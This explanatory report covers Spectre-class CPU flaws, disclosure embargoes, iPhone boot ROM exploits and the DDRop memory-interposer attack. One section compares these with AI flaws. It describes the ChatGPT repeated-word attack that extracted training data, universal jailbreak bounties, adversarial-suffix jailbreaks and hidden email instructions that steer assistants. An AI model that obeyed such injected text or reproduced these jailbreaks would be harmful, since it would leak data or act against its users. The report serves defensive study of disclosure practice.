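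AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET. It does not name the patch or a kernel version that includes it. The Hacker News points out that administrators have to know the patch's title to check whether their machines have it.

Intel paid the researchers a bonus but changed nothing. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), a short announcement, says that existing guidance already covers this behaviour and that the company plans no additions. The Hacker News checked that guidance and found no mention of interrupts. Arm also pointed to its existing guidance, and added that the technique would not give an attacker direct control over where its processors guess.

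Intel's decision is defensible as a judgement about immediate risk. An attacker on an Intel chip can only redirect the kernel to places it already jumps to. For the attack to work, one of those places must contain code that leaks data, and the attacker must control the right registers at that moment. Trujillo and Yan reply that earlier researchers have found both conditions in Linux, and they expect a complete attack to be possible.

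Intel would also have trouble using the obvious repair, clearing the predictor again after each interrupt, because the attack on its chips depends on the predictor's history being the same each time, and clearing it would make it more uniform. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should help, but older ones do not.

Seven weeks after Intel's announcement, another group, VUSec, published a complete attack on Intel machines that uses a different method, in *Branch Target Reuse* (2026). The attack involves just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs and delete it later. The processor's predictions about the deleted code can survive and apply to the new code that replaces it. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that on an Intel computer running Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings, the attack read 8 bytes a second and recovered the administrator's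 scrambled password in three to five minutes.

### Why the class stayed open

Most of these repairs removed one way of controlling the predictor. Processors still execute instructions speculatively, and wrong predictions still leave traces. In 2019 Mcilroy and colleagues gave a general argument for why such leaks are hard to eliminate.

They distinguish a computer's visible state, σ, from its hidden state, μ. The visible state is what the processor's specification describes, such as the contents of registers and memory. The hidden state includes the caches and predictors. Many hidden states can correspond to one visible state, so two of them, μ₀ and μ₁, may look identical to a program while the next instructions run faster from one than from the other:

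μ₀ and μ₁ both correspond to σ, but time(μ₀) ≠ time(μ₁).

A program can therefore leave one bit of information in the hidden state and recover it with a clock. Spectre is not an erratum like those in AMD's lists, because the processor follows its specification throughout. Caches and predictors are useful because of the same difference in running time. Mcilroy and colleagues also show that an attacker can amplify even a tiny time difference until a very coarse clock can detect it.

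They had tried to find a software defence for V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. In their most ambitious attempt, the engine kept a number that was 1 while the program was on the correct path and became 0 when the processor guessed wrong. The engine multiplied every address by this number before reading from memory, so a read on the wrong path fetched only address 0. They proved that this stops variant 1 in their mathematical model of a processor.

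The proof does not extend to variant 2, since an attacker who can make the processor jump to any instruction can skip the ones that set the number to 0. "Spectre is here to stay" reports no software defence against variant 4, which "defeats everything we could think of". The protections were also fragile, and a V8 engineer once accidentally removed some of them by adding an optimisation.

Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that no known software defence could keep secrets from untrusted code in the same process, and Chrome came to rely on site isolation instead. Their conclusion is about the processors of 2019 and does not prove that a defence is impossible, but it has held up well. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that several processors built on RISC-V, a newer instruction set, are also vulnerable to all the major variants. Software defences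 written for Intel, AMD and ARM chips do not transfer to them directly.

### The case for the repairs

Many of the mitigations have still done well if the goal is to make attacks too difficult to carry out. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) sets that goal, accepting that there is no complete defence against Spectre. The 2018 demonstration by Kocher and colleagues leaked about 10 kilobytes a second, while TONTOU, which needed precise timing and relied on an older attack, leaked about five bytes a second. The comparison is rough, because the 2018 program attacked code written for the demonstration rather than a protected kernel. Attacks can also become easier again, as they did when Branch Target Reuse appeared a few weeks after TONTOU.

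Some designs block a whole subclass of Spectre attacks. According to Trujillo and Yan, newer AMD processors do not predict indirect jumps and calls in the kernel, so an attacker has no predictor to train there. Canella and colleagues judged that a processor could in theory stop every Spectre attack by tracking data it has loaded on a guess and not using that data in further steps.

*Triosecuris* (2026), a formally verified defence, takes a similarly general approach to jumps and returns. It assumes an attacker who can make the processor guess any address in the victim's program. A defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against new ways of training the predictor. The proof covers a model of a processor, and real chips may behave in ways the model omits.

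### Cloudflare Workers: a deployed defence under attack

Cloudflare's argument about cost has since been tested on its own service, Cloudflare Workers, which runs small JavaScript programs for customers on servers around the world. To start them quickly, the service puts thousands of customers' programs in one process, an arrangement that Chrome's developers had abandoned as impossible to defend. Cloudflare tried to make it safe by restricting clocks more than browser makers had. It froze them while a program was calculating, and it banned extra threads as well as shared memory.

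In 2021 an attack on this system leaked 120 bits an hour. In response Cloudflare added Dynamic Process Isolation, which watches the processor's performance counters and moves a suspicious program into its own process. Martin Schwarzl, who had worked on the 2021 attack and the defence, later attacked the system again from inside Cloudflare. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, found that its main assumptions no longer held:

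- **Programs have no precise clock.** The attacking program asked another computer for the time over the network, and amplified each cache trace until this imprecise clock could detect it.
- **An attack is too slow to succeed in one run.** A run was supposed to end after 30 seconds of processor time, but in one Cloudflare feature each incoming message reset the limit. The researchers kept a single run going for more than 20 hours, and the defence isolated a program only after its run had finished.
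- **An attack looks different from ordinary work.** The detector divided the number of wrong branch guesses by a measure of how often the processor looked up the addresses of instructions. Constant network messages increased the second number, so the ratio looked normal.

In most cases, the attacker could get into the same process as the victim just by sending the victim's program a request, because Cloudflare's scheduler then started that program in the attacker's process.

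The new attack leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16 per cent accuracy. Stealing a 100-character login token would have taken almost seven hours in 2021 and now takes a little over a minute. Schwarzl and colleagues stole such a token from their own program on Cloudflare's live system. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone else had used the attack.

Schwarzl and Pedersen describe three repairs in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*. Cloudflare improved the detector so that it no longer waits for a program to finish. It adopted a version of V8 that removes the type of pointer the attack relied on. Since September 2025 it has also used memory protection keys, a processor feature that locks each customer's memory against access by other customers in the same process.

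The keys are the most promising of the three because they do not depend on recognising an attack. But in 2018 Canella and colleagues bypassed such keys on Intel chips with one of their new Meltdown-type attacks, which newer Intel chips block. A processor also has far fewer keys than the number of customers Cloudflare runs in one process. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither the keys nor the changes to V8 fully defend against Spectre.

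### Telling a class-level defence from an instance-level one

A defence against one variant can look much like a defence against the whole class until someone breaks it. One way to tell them apart in advance is to suppose that an attacker has found a new method that gives them full control of the weak part. The defence covers the whole class if the secret would still be safe, and only the known variants otherwise.

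| Defence | Suppose the attacker can | Is the secret still safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Retpolines | Steer every prediction of a return | No |
| Safe RET | Change the return stack at any moment | No |
| Cloudflare's detector | Attack without looking unusual | No |
| No prediction of indirect jumps in the kernel | Train the jump predictor at will | Yes, though returns need their own protection |
| Page-table isolation | Read everything in a program's page table | Yes, for almost all of the kernel's memory |
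| Site isolation | Read everything in a web page's process | Yes, for other sites' data, if the processor keeps processes apart |

Anyone could have applied this test to retpolines in 2018, without knowing about Retbleed. The answer always depends on the part and the boundary, as the conditions in the last column show. For instance, site isolation makes attacks within a process much less useful, but it relies on the separation between processes, which several later variants attacked.

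A defence that fails the test may still be worth having. Retpolines protected older computers against the known form of variant 2 for four years, and no defence against the whole class of attacks was fast enough for the computers' owners to accept. Engineers can use the test mainly to identify which defences they should expect to repair again. Developers of AI models face a similar run of jailbreaks, and the equivalent test for them is to assume that an attacker can choose every word the model produces and work out what harm could follow.

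## Keeping a flaw secret when no fix exists: chips and models

Researchers who find a new Spectre attack usually tell the chip makers months before they tell the public, under an agreed period of secrecy called an embargo. For most software flaws, an embargo gives the vendor time to prepare an update that removes the flaw. Chip makers could not prepare such an update for Spectre, and AI developers have none for jailbreaks, so keeping these flaws secret needs some other justification.

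### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally publishes its findings after 90 days, which would have been 30 August, but on 7 August it extended the deadline. According to a confidential Intel document that TechTarget describes, Intel told computer makers about the flaw on 29 November, under a non-disclosure agreement, and planned to announce it publicly on 9 January 2018. Computer makers therefore learned of the flaw six months after Intel did and six weeks before the planned announcement. TechTarget found no explanation for the delay.

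Linux developers could not keep their part of the work secret, because they discuss every change to the kernel in public. According to the Taipei Times (2018), researchers in Graz had shared the KAISER patch in mid-2017, and it later became the main mitigation for Meltdown. Outsiders then noticed how urgently kernel developers were working on it. Willison (2018) quotes one outsider who thought the change looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

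The technology news site The Register published the story on 2 January 2018, a week before the planned disclosure. Google (2018) released its own account the next day, giving press reports and growing speculation as the reason.

The early release mattered most to companies that hadn't known about the flaws. Data Center Dynamics reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been preparing their cloud services for months, while smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news. Six of the smaller companies, including DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH, began sharing what they could find out, and others soon joined them.

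Smaller operating systems were treated no better. FreeBSD's security team heard about the flaws in late December, and OpenBSD's developers got no warning. A later post to a mailing list for African network operators, *Datacenters in our region & CPU security flaws*, links to an article in which OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, calls the handling of the disclosure "incredibly bad". The post suggests that operators in the region organise as Linode and the others had, because one of them was getting little information about the next processor flaw from vendors it paid for support.

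Intel did not tell US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, until 3 January. It explained that it had "no indication" of anyone exploiting the flaws (MacRumors, 2018). Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some of Intel's customers, including Chinese technology companies, had heard earlier.

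### The Senate hearing of July 2018

On 11 July 2018, the US Senate's commerce committee held a hearing on the embargo, but Intel declined to send a witness. The committee's chairman, John Thune, complained that only IBM had reported contacting the government before the flaws became public, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate the response. Arm's witness replied that Arm had also told the government, but only after telling the manufacturers that use its designs.

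According to MeriTalk's (2018) coverage of the hearing, Intel and other companies blamed the leak for how late the government was told. This excuse is weak because the leak came one week before the planned announcement. Without it, the government might have had a few more days' notice, while some companies had seven months.

Thune was also concerned that Huawei had known before the American government did, although he allowed that telling Huawei was "perhaps necessary". Art Manion of CERT/CC, who co-wrote the checkm8 note, doubted that anyone could keep such information from the Chinese government entirely. He called the coordination "reasonably successful" but thought it should have included more vendors and the American government.

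Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the equivalent House committee, made a more practical criticism in a letter to CERT/CC. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes their warning that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk. Their warning was supported by events in January, when Intel had to tell customers to stop installing its first Spectre microcode because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

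CyberScoop's report on the hearing noted that telling more companies about a flaw gives more of them time to test, but also makes a leak more likely. The vendors quickly changed how they notified the government. When researchers found further variants that spring, several companies told the government more than a month before they told the public.

### What the time produced

Later embargoes on processor flaws have been about as long as the first. The table compares them with two boot ROM flaws and with a firmware flaw from 2026.

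| Flaw | Vendor first knew | Public | Time kept secret | Ready by publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre | 1 June 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 7 months | Mitigations from the largest vendors, some unfinished |
| checkm8 | No advance report | September 2019 | None | Nothing for phones already sold |
| Branch Privilege Injection | September 2024 | May 2025 | 8 months | Intel microcode |
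| TONTOU | 5 February 2026 | August 2026 | 6 months | A Linux patch for AMD chips |
| usbliter8 | Date not public | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | Nothing for phones already sold |
| Network-boot flaw in server firmware | May 2026 | October 2026 | 5 months, with 8 planned | A fix in the source code, but not on most servers |

If a flaw has no fix, an embargo is useful only when someone can build a mitigation before it ends. The Meltdown embargo, which ended in January 2018, let vendors have mitigations ready soon after the announcement. The TONTOU embargo helped owners of AMD chips, but owners of Intel chips waited six months before learning that Intel saw no need for a fix, as Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* notes.

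Apple could not fix the boot ROM flaws in phones it had already sold. The researcher axi0mX published checkm8 without an embargo, and it is hard to see how an embargo would have helped owners of those phones. Paradigm Shift, the team behind usbliter8, coordinated its release with Apple. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the team then published the technical details and a working attack on the same day. Advance notice still lets a manufacturer check its newer designs and answer customers' questions, but a few weeks should be enough for that.

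A long embargo also harms buyers in a way that is peculiar to unpatchable flaws. Intel launched a new line of desktop processors in October 2017, four months after Horn's report, and people who bought them had no way of knowing about Meltdown. They have the flaw for as long as they keep the computer, whereas someone who buys a program during an embargo on a software flaw gets the fix later along with everyone else.

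### When someone else finds the flaw

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Vendors have usually assumed that anyone else is unlikely to discover it independently within a few months, which was doubtful even in 2017. Communications of the ACM notes that several other research teams found the processor flaws after Horn did. The discoveries came within months of one another, though the processors had been vulnerable for many years. The researchers had been reading the same work on caches and speculation, so they were likely to have the same idea at about the same time.

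AI models may make this more common. In May 2026, Google's firmware security team used its Gemini models to find a serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most manufacturers use to build their servers' start-up software. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw, a faulty calculation dating from April 2008. An attacker who can reach a server while it starts up over a network can crash it or, if they know its exact firmware, run their own code before the operating system loads.

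The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes how the two companies used different methods to find the same flaw, which people had missed for 18 years. Google's system cross-checked possible flaws and tested whether an attacker could reach them before an engineer saw them. Anthropic's model had only the code, with no crash reports to suggest where to look, and it also wrote a fix and tests for the flaw.

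The companies coordinated through Akrites, an organisation set up that year with the Linux Foundation, according to 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026). They planned to announce the flaw in January 2027. But in September AMI, a firmware supplier, mistakenly posted a description of the flaw and a proposed fix on the project's public site, according to Ars Technica's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). The project published a warning on 22 October, after the finders noticed the post. As with Meltdown, work on an open-source patch ended the embargo early.

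The fix then had to pass from the open-source project to firmware suppliers and server makers before it reached anyone's machine. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. During that time, attackers can study the patch to learn how the flaw works.

Two weeks before it published that account, Anthropic had shortened the deadlines it gives other companies for flaws it finds in their software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the usual 90 days with 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Anthropic's reasons are that models can help write fixes faster and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It says it is seeing more rediscoveries but gives no figures.

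One firmware flaw does not establish a rediscovery rate, and the case for shorter deadlines is stronger for open-source code than for processors. Anyone can run a model over open-source code such as EDK II, but a processor's detailed design is secret, so outsiders have to experiment on the chip itself and may take longer to rediscover a flaw. Mitigations for chips also take longer to build and test. Anthropic makes an exception for flaws that vendors cannot fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard, and agrees a timetable with the vendor. A processor flaw would presumably qualify.

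### Proposals for reporting flaws in models

Researchers who find flaws in AI models have had no equally settled routine. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), by Musser, Lohn and colleagues, came out of a workshop of security specialists, AI researchers and lawyers. It recommends sharing more information about attacks and extending existing procedures for software vulnerabilities to AI rather than inventing separate ones. It also acknowledges that many AI flaws do not fit procedures that assume a vendor will eventually patch the product.

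Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee wanted a separate process. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), they point out that harmful or biased output may be a serious flaw even when no attacker is involved. This makes it harder to decide whether a report is valid. A processor has a specification, but a chatbot's developer can dismiss almost any bad answer as a rare mistake or as outside the product's purpose. They propose four remedies:

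- The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for and how it should behave, so that reporters have something to measure it against.
- The developer widens the scope of the process when people report kinds of harm that nobody had anticipated.
- Automated tests check whether a reported problem recurs.
- An independent panel settles disputes between the reporter and the developer.

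Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focus on the people who report flaws. They propose a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. They also want developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and to promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. Finally, they propose a shared centre that would pass each report to every company it might concern, because a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

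Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines for software are shorter, whereas Sinha and colleagues favour longer disclosure periods for AI flaws. The chip embargoes suggest that the length of these periods should depend on how long mitigation takes, and that the absence of a fix is not enough reason to extend them.

### The word that ChatGPT could not keep repeating

A 2023 disclosure shows how little a 90-day embargo may change in a model. On 11 July, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it sometimes switched to other text after many repetitions. Some of this text was copied exactly from its training data and included people's contact details. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data.

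The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. Within days, users noticed that ChatGPT had started flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a possible violation of its rules.

This stopped the published attack, but the model had still memorised the text. The researchers had made the same distinction when they announced their results. A filter can block a prompt that asks for endless repetition, but removing memorised text would require changing the model or how OpenAI trained it. In the terms used for chips, OpenAI had mitigated one variant but not the whole class. It could have added that filter in much less than 90 days.

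Companies also treat the two kinds of problem differently in their reward programmes. In October 2025, Google announced a programme for its AI products that pays for reports of attacks with security consequences, such as making an assistant take an action its user did not want. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, which users are supposed to report through the product. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against a new version of its classifiers, meaning one that works across many forbidden questions. OpenAI offered the same amount that summer for a universal jailbreak on questions about biological weapons, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings.

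Such an agreement is reasonable for a prompt that could help someone make a weapon, but unlike an embargo, it has no planned end. The public may never learn that the attack worked, or whether the company stopped it. The Inception jailbreak suggests that a privately closed report is also weak evidence that the attack was stopped.

### How long to wait, and whom to tell

A provider can add a new filter to a hosted model in days, since it does not have to wait for server makers or for customers to install anything. Keeping a jailbreak secret for a long time is therefore harder to justify than keeping a processor flaw secret. Other people are also more likely to find a jailbreak in the meantime, because they need no special equipment and millions of users are already trying unusual prompts.

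Users who know about a flaw can limit the harm it does, even when no fix exists. A company that knows its assistant may follow instructions hidden in an email can stop it from sending money or deleting files without approval. The company needs to know that the weakness exists and what an attacker could achieve, but it rarely needs the exact prompt. Researchers can therefore announce the class of flaw early and keep working prompts private for longer, especially prompts that produce dangerous information. The announcement may help attackers find their own prompts, so a short delay while providers add filters is still worthwhile.

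Deciding whom to tell is harder when one attack works on many companies' models. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published strings of odd characters that got past the safety training of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, although they had calculated the strings using open-weight models. They warned the companies beforehand. But a researcher who tells only the best-known developers repeats the mistake of 2017, when the largest cloud companies knew about the Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws and smaller ones did not. Businesses that build products on someone else's model may need as much warning as the developer, because they decide which data and tools the model can access.

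CERT/CC or a centre like the one Longpre and colleagues propose could pass on these warnings, and CERT/CC has already published one for Inception. A coordinator also has to decide how many companies it can tell before a leak becomes likely. Leaks should be less of a problem for hosted models, because the flaw has to stay secret for only a week or two rather than seven months.

With open-weight models, a private warning cannot reach most of the people who need it, because the developer does not know who is running copies. The developer can change the next version, but users of the current one have to protect themselves. They can add classifiers or limit the model's permissions if they know about the flaw, and the developer can inform all of them only by disclosing it publicly.

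## checkm8 and usbliter8: boot flaws that need the device in hand

checkm8 and usbliter8 let someone run their own software before iOS starts, and both will work for the life of the affected phones. Apple has not recalled any iPhones over either attack, and most owners of those phones have probably never heard of them. The attacks have caused little alarm mainly because an attacker has to have the phone in hand, so the risk depends on who is likely to get hold of it.

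### A chain of checks with an emergency entrance

In an iPhone, the boot ROM checks Apple's signature on the bootloader, and the bootloader checks Apple's signature on the kernel. According to Apple, signatures also cover the kernel's extensions and the cellular modem's software. Only Apple can produce these signatures, so the phone refuses to run a file that anyone else has altered.

An attacker who controls the boot ROM's code as it runs can skip the signature check and start a bootloader that skips the next check too. To exploit EntrySign, the flaw in AMD's microcode updates, researchers had to forge a file that passed the signature check.

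When a failed update leaves a phone without a working bootloader, only the boot ROM is certain to be intact. Apple therefore gave the boot ROM a recovery mode called DFU (Device Firmware Update), which accepts a signed bootloader from a computer over USB. This makes the boot ROM more complex, because it needs code that handles data from an unknown computer before anything has checked that data. Attackers exploit both checkm8 and usbliter8 through this mode.

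### The checkm8 flaw

When a USB transfer begins, the recovery code reserves a block of memory for the incoming data. It releases the block afterwards, and the phone may then use that memory for something else. On the A5 to A11 chips, the code could keep the block's address after releasing it, and a later transfer could overwrite whatever was there by then. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can take over the program.

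Programmers usually correct this kind of mistake by clearing the stored address, which can take a single line of code. Apple could do that only in new chips, because the flawed code is in read-only memory. An attacker can't alter that memory either, so any changes they make exist only in working memory and disappear when the phone restarts.

The previous public boot ROM exploit, by George Hotz in 2010, affected the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4. axi0mX published checkm8 in September 2019. Trail of Bits' analysis from the same day, *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, noted that Apple was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8 and predicted that it would not revise the chip, since it had not released a corrected iPhone 4 either. Apple kept selling the iPhone 8 until the following spring.

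The "jailbreaks" in the title are programs that remove Apple's restrictions on what software an iPhone can run. AI researchers later borrowed the word.

### What stands between the attacker and the data

CERT/CC's note on checkm8 gives three reasons why the harm is limited. An attacker needs the phone itself, connected to a computer and in DFU mode. A restart removes the attacker's software. The attacker also cannot reach data guarded by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the owner's passcode or fingerprint.

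The need for physical access rules out the worst kind of attack, in which one criminal sends a malicious message to millions of phones, but it doesn't stop a police laboratory that has the phone.

Entering DFU mode also restarts the phone, which helps protect the owner's data. Once someone has unlocked an iPhone after switching it on, the keys to most of its files stay in memory, even while the screen is locked. Restarting clears them, so an attacker who uses checkm8 on a locked phone starts with nearly all the personal data encrypted.

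The attacker's loss of control at restart matters most to owners who get their phones back. Someone who borrows a phone for ten minutes could use checkm8 to load spying software, but that software would stop at the next restart. Trail of Bits notes that nobody can tell whether an iPhone has been attacked this way, so a worried owner should restart it. Restarting does not help if the attacker has already copied the files.

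### The Secure Enclave as a second barrier

The Secure Enclave is part of the same chip as the main processor but has its own boot ROM and software. It uses a secret number, the UID, which is different in every phone and which no software can read. The phone derives the key to the owner's files from the passcode and the UID together:

key = F(passcode, UID)

Because the UID never leaves the chip, an attacker has to guess passcodes on the phone itself and cannot copy the encrypted files to a faster computer to guess them there. Apple designed the calculation F to take about 80 milliseconds per guess. The Enclave also imposes a growing delay after wrong guesses. Apple documents delays on a Mac's login screen that rise from one minute to eight hours. An iPhone's owner can also set the phone to erase itself after ten wrong passcodes in a row.

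Without those delays, only the 80 milliseconds would slow an attacker down:

| Passcode | Possible combinations | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| Six lower-case letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5½ years |

In 2013, before iPhones had a Secure Enclave, Trail of Bits used Hotz's exploit to guess passcodes and access user data. The oldest phones that checkm8 affects, the iPhone 4S, 5 and 5c, also lack an Enclave, so the third limit in CERT/CC's note never applied to them. By 2020, forensic software could try every four-digit passcode on an iPhone 5 in about 12 minutes, close to the figure in the table.

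A boot ROM exploit can turn on the chip's debugging interface, which Apple calls "demoting" the phone. On newer phones, an attacker who wants the owner's data also has to avoid doing this. According to a 2016 Apple presentation cited by Trail of Bits, demoting the phone forces the Enclave to change its UID key, after which nobody can decrypt the data.

### When the second barrier failed

Ten months after checkm8, the Chinese research group Pangu presented a flaw in the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM. It affected only some chips, among them the A10 in the iPhone 7, and an attacker first needed control of the main processor, which checkm8 provided. Apple could not correct this flaw in existing phones either. An attacker who controls the Enclave can in principle remove the delays between guesses and try passcodes at the speeds in the table. At that rate, guessing a six-digit passcode on an iPhone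 7 would take about a day.

Apple could still change the Enclave's software, and in iOS 14, released in September 2020, it made the Enclave refuse to unlock the owner's data if an A10 or A11 phone had started from DFU mode. People who wanted to use checkm8 on their own iPhone 8 or iPhone X then had to turn off the passcode first. On the iPhone 7, they could use Pangu's flaw to disable the new protection.

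Many Macs sold between 2018 and 2020 had the same problem because they contain a T2, a security chip derived from the A10 that controls how the Mac starts and encrypts its disk. In October 2020 the Belgian security consultant Niels Hofmans warned that checkm8 and the Enclave flaw together gave an attacker control of the T2. The chip does not restart every time the Mac does, so restarting the computer might not remove the attacker's software. The T2 also handles the keyboard, so altered software on it could record the owner's password.

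In 2022 Passware, which sells password-recovery tools, offered one that tried about 15 passwords a second on these Macs. At that speed, trying 550,000 common passwords takes about ten hours. A long, unusual password would still take centuries to guess, so the owner's choice of password had become the main protection.

### A seized phone and an ordinary one

The checkm8 flaw is most dangerous to people whose phones may end up with the police, border guards or a hostile government. Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy an iPhone with an A12 chip or later, and advised everyone to use a passcode with letters as well as digits.

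Forensic companies have made these attacks routine. Elcomsoft sells such tools, and its *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) calls boot ROM exploits "an important part of modern low-level forensic acquisition". An examiner who knows the passcode can use such an exploit to copy everything on the phone, including files that iOS leaves out of an ordinary backup. Without the passcode, the examiner gets only the small share of data that the phone needs before anyone unlocks it, unless the Enclave also has a flaw.

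An ordinary owner is more likely to lose a phone to a thief who wants to sell it. That thief may also find checkm8 useful, since sellers soon offered tools based on it for bypassing Activation Lock, Apple's feature for making stolen iPhones useless. Bypassing the lock raises the stolen phone's resale value but does not expose the owner's messages.

For most people still using an iPhone X, software flaws are a bigger worry than checkm8 and a better reason to replace the phone. Apple stopped giving that model new versions of iOS in 2023 and has since released only occasional security updates for it. A flaw in the phone's browser or messaging software may allow an attack from anywhere in the world, and Apple may not fix it, even though it could.

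### usbliter8: two mistakes that met

Paradigm Shift's usbliter8 attack, from June 2026, combines a fault in the Synopsys-designed USB controller with a setting that should have contained it. After several packets, the controller moves its position in memory back by a fixed amount, as though every packet had been full length. If the packets were shorter, it ends up before the start of its own area and overwrites memory that the boot ROM is using.

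Apple's chips include a component called DART that can restrict which memory the USB controller reaches. The boot ROM on the A12 and A13 leaves the controller unrestricted, a mistake Apple seems to have avoided from the A14 onwards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the older A11 is not vulnerable to this flaw because its USB software resets the address after every packet. Affected products include the iPhone XS, XR and 11, and Apple Watches with the S4 and S5 chips.

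The A13 was harder to attack than the A12 because its boot ROM uses pointer authentication, a general defence against memory errors. Pointer authentication marks the addresses a program will return to so that the chip can detect tampering. This blocked the simplest way of taking over the program, but Paradigm Shift found a less direct way that worked.

Like checkm8, usbliter8 requires the attacker to have the phone in hand, but it also requires extra equipment. An ordinary computer cannot send packets that break the USB rules this badly, so the exploit runs on a small programmable board. In Infosecurity Magazine's view, this limits widespread abuse but leaves a greater risk for seized, stolen or unattended devices. Needing the board will not hinder a forensic laboratory, because hobbyists buy such boards for a few dollars.

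Elcomsoft needed less than four weeks to adapt the exploit for the A12. Paradigm Shift's version could turn on debugging and start modified software, but only in a form that most existing tools could not handle. Elcomsoft added the ability to read and write memory and made the attack work with standard tools for restoring iPhones. It published these changes, partly to keep other developers from building incompatible versions. Because no update can fix a boot ROM flaw, such improvements stay useful, and a published flaw can only become easier to exploit.

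The main uncertainty is whether usbliter8 will help attackers break the Secure Enclave. TechNadu's *Usbliter8 Exploit Targets Apple SecureROM in Older iPhones, iPhone XS–11* reports that Macs are not affected and that, according to Apple, the exploit gives no direct access to user data and does not bypass data protection. Paradigm Shift agrees that usbliter8 does not directly break the Enclave, but warns that it opens more ways to attack it. Apple's statement may well remain true, because the A12 and A13 have newer Enclaves than the iPhone 7. But Apple could have said the same of the iPhone 7 in early 2020, before Pangu presented a flaw in that phone's Enclave in July.

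People who followed Trail of Bits' advice in 2019 mostly bought the phones that usbliter8 now affects. The advice was still good, since they had almost seven years without a public boot ROM attack. But replacing a device removes only the known flaws, and the new device's boot ROM is just as permanent.

In June 2026 the iPhone 11 still ran current iOS, but Apple had already left the XS and XR out of iOS 26. Gadget Hacks wrote that month that the affected devices still ran current iOS, which was wrong for the XS and XR. Current iOS still protects an iPhone 11 owner against remote attacks, so a new phone would add little for someone who does not expect a laboratory to examine their phone, but a journalist who crosses hostile borders has a good reason to upgrade now.

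### DDRop: when the attacker runs the building

An attacker usually has to take an iPhone from its owner. A company that rents a cloud server, however, never handles the machine, and the cloud provider's staff can open it at any time. Confidential computing is supposed to make this acceptable. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the technology can keep even the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that the machine ran the customer's code.

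Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which EntrySign put at risk, do this with encryption keys that stay in the processor. The processor can check that the memory holds properly encrypted data, but not that the data is up to date, a property security engineers call freshness. The thief who writes an old count of wrong PIN guesses back to a laptop's flash chip exploits the same weakness.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the server. The interposer drops writes chosen by the attacker, so the old data stays in memory, decrypts correctly, and is accepted as new. The parts cost $159 per system in a production run of ten. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as a cloud provider does.

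On Intel's TDX, the attack goes after the page tables, which determine what memory each virtual machine can reach:

1. The attacker leaves prepared data in a piece of memory.
2. Intel's trusted firmware takes that memory for a new page table and fills it with empty entries.
3. The interposer drops those writes, so the attacker's data stays there and serves as the page table.
4. A virtual machine belonging to the attacker can now reach any part of the server's memory.

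The researchers used this access to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which allows the host to read it. They could only scramble the encrypted setting, so each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. They then copied the machine's memory and restored the original setting, leaving no sign of tampering. In a second attack, they changed the record of what their own virtual machine had run at start-up, and Intel's firmware signed a statement that the virtual machine was a trusted program. TDX has an optional stronger mode that stops the first attack but not the second.

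The forged statement is the more worrying result for a customer, who has no other way to check a remote machine. A valid signature indicates that a genuine Intel processor produced the statement, but does not by itself show whose building the processor is in or what somebody has plugged into the memory slot.

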